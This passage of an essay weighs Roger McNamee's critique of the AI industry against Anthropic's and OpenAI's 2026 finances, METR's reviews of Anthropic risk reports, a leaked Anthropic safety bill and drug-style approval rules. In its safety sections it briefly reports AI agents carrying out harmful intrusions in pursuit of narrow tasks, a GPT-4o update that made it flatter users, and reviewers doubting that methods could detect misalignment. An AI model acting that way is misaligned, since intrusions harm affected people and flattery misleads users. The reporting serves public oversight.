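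Tully reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. At the end of 2025, it was earning less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, adds that its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year. Some customers may cost Anthropic more than they pay, but as a group they paid about twice what it spent on computing in the second quarter.

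Most of the company's $80.7 billion headline loss for that half-year was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debts that lenders can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, so the loss is a poor measure of how the business performed.

Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter, but growth slowed from 144% to 47% over the quarter, and a $974 million operating profit turned into a $567 million loss, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic blamed $5 billion of expensive short-term computing and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company's adjusted profit margin, which also leaves out pay in shares, fell from 19% to 15%. Pay in shares is a real cost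 to the other shareholders, so the adjusted figure overstates Anthropic's profitability. The second quarter was the company's only profitable one in seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

The bigger worry is the roughly $895 billion Anthropic has committed to spend, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due by September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, MarketWatch reports. The $69.8 billion is about equal to a year of sales at the third-quarter rate, though Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

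After September 2027, the payments average about $116 billion a year until 2030. To keep computing at about half of revenue, as it was in the second quarter, Anthropic will need sales of around $240 billion a year, three and a half times the current rate. Its sales grew 47% in one quarter, so it could reach that level. But Tully calculates that about 70% of $630 billion in contracts can't be cancelled, so Anthropic must pay for that capacity even if demand falls short.

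McNamee also predicted that the IPO would let existing investors "cash out" and would not make new ones rich. He was partly right about the sellers. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), existing shareholders would sell alongside the company, which would receive nothing from their sales. But Anthropic also raised money for itself, including about $12 billion before fees from selling 147 million extra shares to the banks that ran the offering (Anthropic, 2026).

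Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $94 billion, which ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) called a record. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at just over $97, on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows. By 4 December they were 45% above the offer price. New investors have done well so far, but two weeks of trading is too little to tell whether they paid too much for a business whose largest expenses are still to come.

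### OpenAI stalls

OpenAI's figures fit McNamee's argument better. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the company's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. This was roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. She also reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and is struggling to raise $20 billion more.

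Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts OpenAI's operating loss for its latest quarter at $13.5 billion. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, says Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's. That implies OpenAI took in about $10 billion and spent well over two dollars for each dollar of revenue. Much of the spending goes on research and new models, so the loss doesn't prove that OpenAI loses money on each answer it sells.

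Two flat months are a short record, and they followed a quarter of almost 50% revenue growth. OpenAI also isn't about to run out of money. A source told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for nearly three years at the current rate. But its trouble fits McNamee's view that there isn't room for everyone. Forlini reports that Anthropic has taken much of the business market and that Google's newest model is gaining customers.

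### When models get cheaper

McNamee told Duran that Chinese developers had matched American models for "less than 1% of the cost", which he took as proof that LLMs are a commodity. The 1% figure is hard to believe as a comparison of whole programmes, but training costs do fall quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that costs $600 million to train this year would cost $100 million next year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than extra computing.

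AI models can keep improving through better methods even if making them bigger brings smaller and smaller gains. This complicates the "dead end" argument and the claim in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (Storm, 2025) that the industry's strategy of adding ever more data, chips and money "must fail".

Cheaper training helps every developer, including those trying to catch up, so a leader may not stay ahead long enough to recover its costs. Kaplan, however, still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Competition is already pushing prices down. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Falling prices could also bring in many more customers, so the outcome depends on whether demand grows faster than prices fall.

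The journalist Derek Thompson, who used to find the case for a bubble more convincing, now thinks AI may be a rare exception to the usual pattern, in which companies build a new technology too fast and revenue arrives too late. He points to "a similarly historic surge of revenue" alongside the historic spending. McNamee can reply that customers as well as investors get carried away in a boom, and that computing contracts run for many years while most customers can leave much sooner. Anthropic's results make it hard to argue that nobody will pay for AI, but they don't settle his claim that too many companies are chasing the same customers.

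### What the pressure does to safety

McNamee mostly leaves readers to connect the financial argument with safety. When he writes about the bubble, he describes a danger to the economy. But the connection follows easily from his other views. If companies put shareholders first, a company short of money has more reason to release a product early and keep users coming back, as OpenAI did when it declared its "Code Orange".

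Financial weakness would also make lawsuits less of a threat, because a company that expects to go bankrupt has little reason to fear damages it will never pay. But a company that runs out of money stops training new models, and one that plans to sell shares to the public has a reputation to protect.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research, and that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Anthropic had more than $100 billion in the bank when it wrote the prospectus, so competition explains its position better than a shortage of money does.

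Safety can also reduce a company's revenue. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, according to Nolan. Applied to its sales for the first nine months, that share comes to around $2 billion, more than its operating loss for the period.

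## Why he rejects self-regulation, and what he would require instead

Anthropic turns away customers who break its usage policies, but it wrote those policies and could drop them at any time. McNamee has no faith in such rules. "The industry has long treated self-regulation as license to do what it pleases," he wrote in April 2023.

He didn't argue for that sentence where it appeared, but his other work gives three reasons. Technology companies have a bad record of keeping promises, they profit from judging their own products leniently, and they face no penalty for breaking their own rules. The first reason counts only against companies with a bad record, but the conflict of interest can lead even an honest company to misjudge a product it badly wants to sell. Without penalties, a company that keeps costly promises may lose sales to rivals that break theirs.

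### Promises kept and dropped

McNamee's evidence about self-regulation comes mostly from Facebook, but researchers have begun to check AI companies too. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI did best with 83%. Companies did worst on the promise to secure their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and 11 of them scored zero. The study could score only what companies had made public, so some of the 11 may have good security that they don't discuss. Even so, outsiders have little reason to feel reassured by the promise if they can't tell whether a company has kept it.

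Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed the company to slowing down or stopping if it couldn't show the risks were under control, even if competitors carried on. The third version drops that commitment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists this among nine complaints from Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility. That is close to McNamee's point, since a company with enough flexibility can drop any rule that becomes inconvenient.

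Amodei also listed decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic badly. The company supported California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, put strict biological safeguards on its models, and delayed the release of one called Mythos. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic volunteered some embarrassing facts. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, for example, that the company had run AI agents without monitoring while they had access to sensitive resources. OpenAI announced the same month that it would slow its development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

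McNamee is too cynical about companies here, since they sometimes choose safety even when it hurts them. But he is right that companies still make that choice themselves.

### Reviewers without power

Anthropic has tried to reduce its conflict of interest by letting outsiders check its work, mainly METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research.

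That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had said that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers never intended. The reviewers' best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the main protection against such a catastrophe will weaken as the models become more capable.

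Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but it removed nothing. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Since 15 October, six METR staff have had almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

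Anthropic can still withhold confidential material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. That is a reasonable motive, but readers can't check METR's conclusions against the redacted evidence.

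METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Under self-regulation, Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold and what happens next.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei compared METR's role to that of government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR's reviews make Anthropic's claims more credible, but they don't give anyone the power to stop a release.

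### A company drafts its own law

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court.

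Independent evaluators would check the models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. But an evaluator that wants its contract renewed would still have a reason to be lenient. The draft also didn't require evaluators to be licensed, and Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI warned that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

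Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of Congress introduced in July, to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought that Anthropic's business interests had won out and that its draft arguably made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Mowshowitz found Anthropic's draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others.

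Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft put proposals the company had promoted for months into legal language and left out some of what it wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company also called the part that would override state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Anthropic proposed outside evaluators, so it probably didn't want to avoid all oversight. But the rules it asked for would rarely let the government overrule it, much as one would expect from McNamee's theory.

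### Existential risk as a sales pitch

McNamee argued in October 2026 that the industry talked about existential risk to make AI seem "inevitable" and to suggest that its makers "should not be held accountable" for the damage. He doesn't spell out his reasoning, but he seems to mean that a company advertises its product's power when it says the product could end humanity, and that if something that powerful is coming whoever builds it, nobody in particular is to blame for building it. He also seems to think that while people argue about extinction, they spend less time asking who should be held accountable for the harm chatbots do now.

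Others had made the argument before him. Galloway (2023), in *Techno-Narcissism*, imagined a Dr Frankenstein who warns that his monster is unstable so that he can later say "I told you so". Galloway also suggested a commercial motive, since OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency and licences keep out new competitors. The linguist Emily Bender complained that fear of "digital minds" distracted from real problems such as the concentration of power, according to Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, whom McNamee cited alongside Bender in 2023, discussed whether the story is a "massive marketing scheme".

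Anthropic's bill gives the argument some support. It would never allow a model to be blocked for making thousands of lonely people more dependent on it, however much harm that did. The bill would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place, but a law about catastrophes still suits a company whose everyday products do smaller kinds of harm.

The argument is much weaker as an explanation of why people fear AI. In 1960, 55 years before OpenAI began, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might be unable to stop a machine that pursued the wrong purpose. Many people who warn about AI today also have nothing to gain from making it look powerful. Butterick is a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight copyright cases over AI. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), he dismisses science-fiction stories about malignant machines, but thinks a catastrophe could come from a failure to make AI do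 what people intend.

Butterick also reports that when workers at an AI company posted about human extinction, journalists asked him whether AI companies had committed "crimes against humanity". If the companies hoped such warnings would protect them from blame, the warnings haven't always done so.

A warning can also be true even if the company giving it profits from it. To show that companies spread the fear to escape blame, McNamee would need evidence like Facebook's internal documents, and he cites none. His essay treats recent intrusions by AI agents as negligence and possible crimes, whereas others see early signs of lost control. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to both poor security and its models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

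### The pause letter

In 2023 McNamee wrote that the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause framed the future of AI "in apocalyptic terms". To learn why people had signed, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people for *Why They're Worried*.

A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described, and almost none had much hope of a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called the industry's methods "just bad engineering" and asked people to imagine a railway run that way. Their complaint resembled McNamee's objection to uncontrolled experiments.

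The study covers only signatories who chose to reply, so it can't show what AI researchers in general believed. It still undermines the idea that concern about AI was mainly an industry story about extinction, and it means that not every signature can be taken as support for the extinction theory.

McNamee thought a pause without a plan for better development "accomplishes nothing", because the same companies would start again with the same incentives. The letter did include a plan, in which outside experts would spend the six months developing audited safety protocols and governments might also step in. McNamee could reply that protocols not backed by law are still self-regulation. Benjamin Kuipers, who signed the letter, told the interviewers that a pause was unlikely partly because the companies didn't trust each other to stop.

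### Safety, privacy and competition

McNamee told Old Goats in 2023 that regulating technology is "not complicated at all" and needs only three things.

McNamee's most ambitious proposal is that companies prove their products are safe before selling them, the standard he says applies to "drugs and aircraft and cars". He wants an agency "a level above the FDA" (the US Food and Drug Administration) to review products, including those already on the market. He believes every consumer technology product would need major changes to pass.

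Such a review has a precedent. After a 1962 law required drug makers to show that their products worked, the FDA examined more than 3,000 drugs already on sale and found nearly a third of them ineffective. The review continued into the 1980s.

Cars are a poor example, however, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. The regulator tests some of them afterwards and can order recalls. The aviation regulator does approve aircraft designs before sale, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Companies can check their own products reasonably well if the government sets the standard and can punish them for cheating. McNamee's examples are therefore consistent with a milder remedy than he wants.

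McNamee would let companies use personal data only to deliver the service a person asked for. Meta could no longer choose ads based on people's conversations with its AI assistant. Taken literally, though, the rule would also ban the early Google search ads he admires, since they used a person's question to sell something. He also sees a security benefit, because he estimates that China could buy at least 15,000 pieces of data on every American from brokers for about $100,000.

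His competition policy is the least developed of the three. He says alternatives to the big companies' products can't reach the market, but he doesn't explain how he would change that.

### How far the comparison with medicines holds

A drug company tests a medicine for a particular condition, at a particular dose, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA considers it safe if the benefits outweigh the harms for those patients. An LLM has no single use to test, since the same model writes code, answers medical questions and keeps lonely people company.

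A regulator could approve these uses separately, with stricter tests for medical advice or companionship aimed at children. People would still use models for other things, much as doctors prescribe drugs for conditions the FDA hasn't approved, but companies couldn't advertise those uses. McNamee suggests a vaguer test of whether a company took "appropriate steps" to eliminate bias and harm. If the test requires eliminating all harm, many approved medicines would fail it.

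Catastrophic risk is harder to test for. METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low, but that the evidence was far from adequate to rule out misalignment. A regulator that wanted proof would have had to block those models or settle for METR's best guess. Models also change much more often than medicines. A single update made GPT-4o flatter people, so a regulator would have to check updates too, and slow checks would delay fixes as well as new faults.

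Requiring approval could also protect the largest companies from competition. If approval cost $50 million, OpenAI would spend 0.1% of its annual revenue on it, but a start-up with $20 million couldn't apply. Galloway quotes the competition scholar Tim Wu as saying that licensing is "the death of competition in most places" that use it. McNamee's safety rule could therefore undermine his competition policy unless it exempted small developers. An exemption would work for most chatbots, but it could also let a small company release a dangerous model without approval.

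Jonathan Alter, who interviewed McNamee, argued that hasty technology laws carry little risk because the next version can easily fix a mistake in the first, whereas a mistake in approving a drug can kill people. McNamee agreed with this framing. But he blames technology companies for children's deaths, so by his own account a regulator that approved the wrong product could also cause deaths. In 2023 he complained that Congress had done nothing about AI since at least 2017, so a quick second law seems unlikely. An agency could revise its rules faster, though it couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded. Excessive caution can also harm patients if it keeps a better diagnostic tool from them.

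AI companies also cite competition with China as an argument against strict rules. McNamee thinks American products win on quality, and he gives aircraft as an example. The example supports his case well, because American manufacturers sell aircraft around the world despite strict certification. An approval rule would also apply to Chinese companies selling in America. But governments also want AI for cyberattacks and weapons, where a safer consumer chatbot doesn't help. A standard FDA review takes about ten months, long enough for a developer to lose its lead. Congress could exempt military work and research, but developers would still lose sales that help pay for that research.

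### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have all passed AI safety laws, but none requires approval before sale. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

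These laws introduce small penalties. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, an amount Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. An incident report could hurt a company more than the fine if it scares customers or helps someone sue.

Companies still write the frameworks, so a law that holds them to their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first to write a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance that sets no binding rules for models it uses internally. Amodei defends this too as necessary flexibility. The Illinois audits should help, as long as the auditors don't depend on the goodwill of the companies they check.

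The thresholds in Anthropic's draft bill mirror California's, so California's law also focuses on disasters and does little about wrong answers, biased hiring or emotional dependence. The three safety laws also don't limit the use of personal data for advertising or make it easier for new companies to compete. Congress could still weaken the state laws by passing Anthropic's draft, which would override some of their rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.
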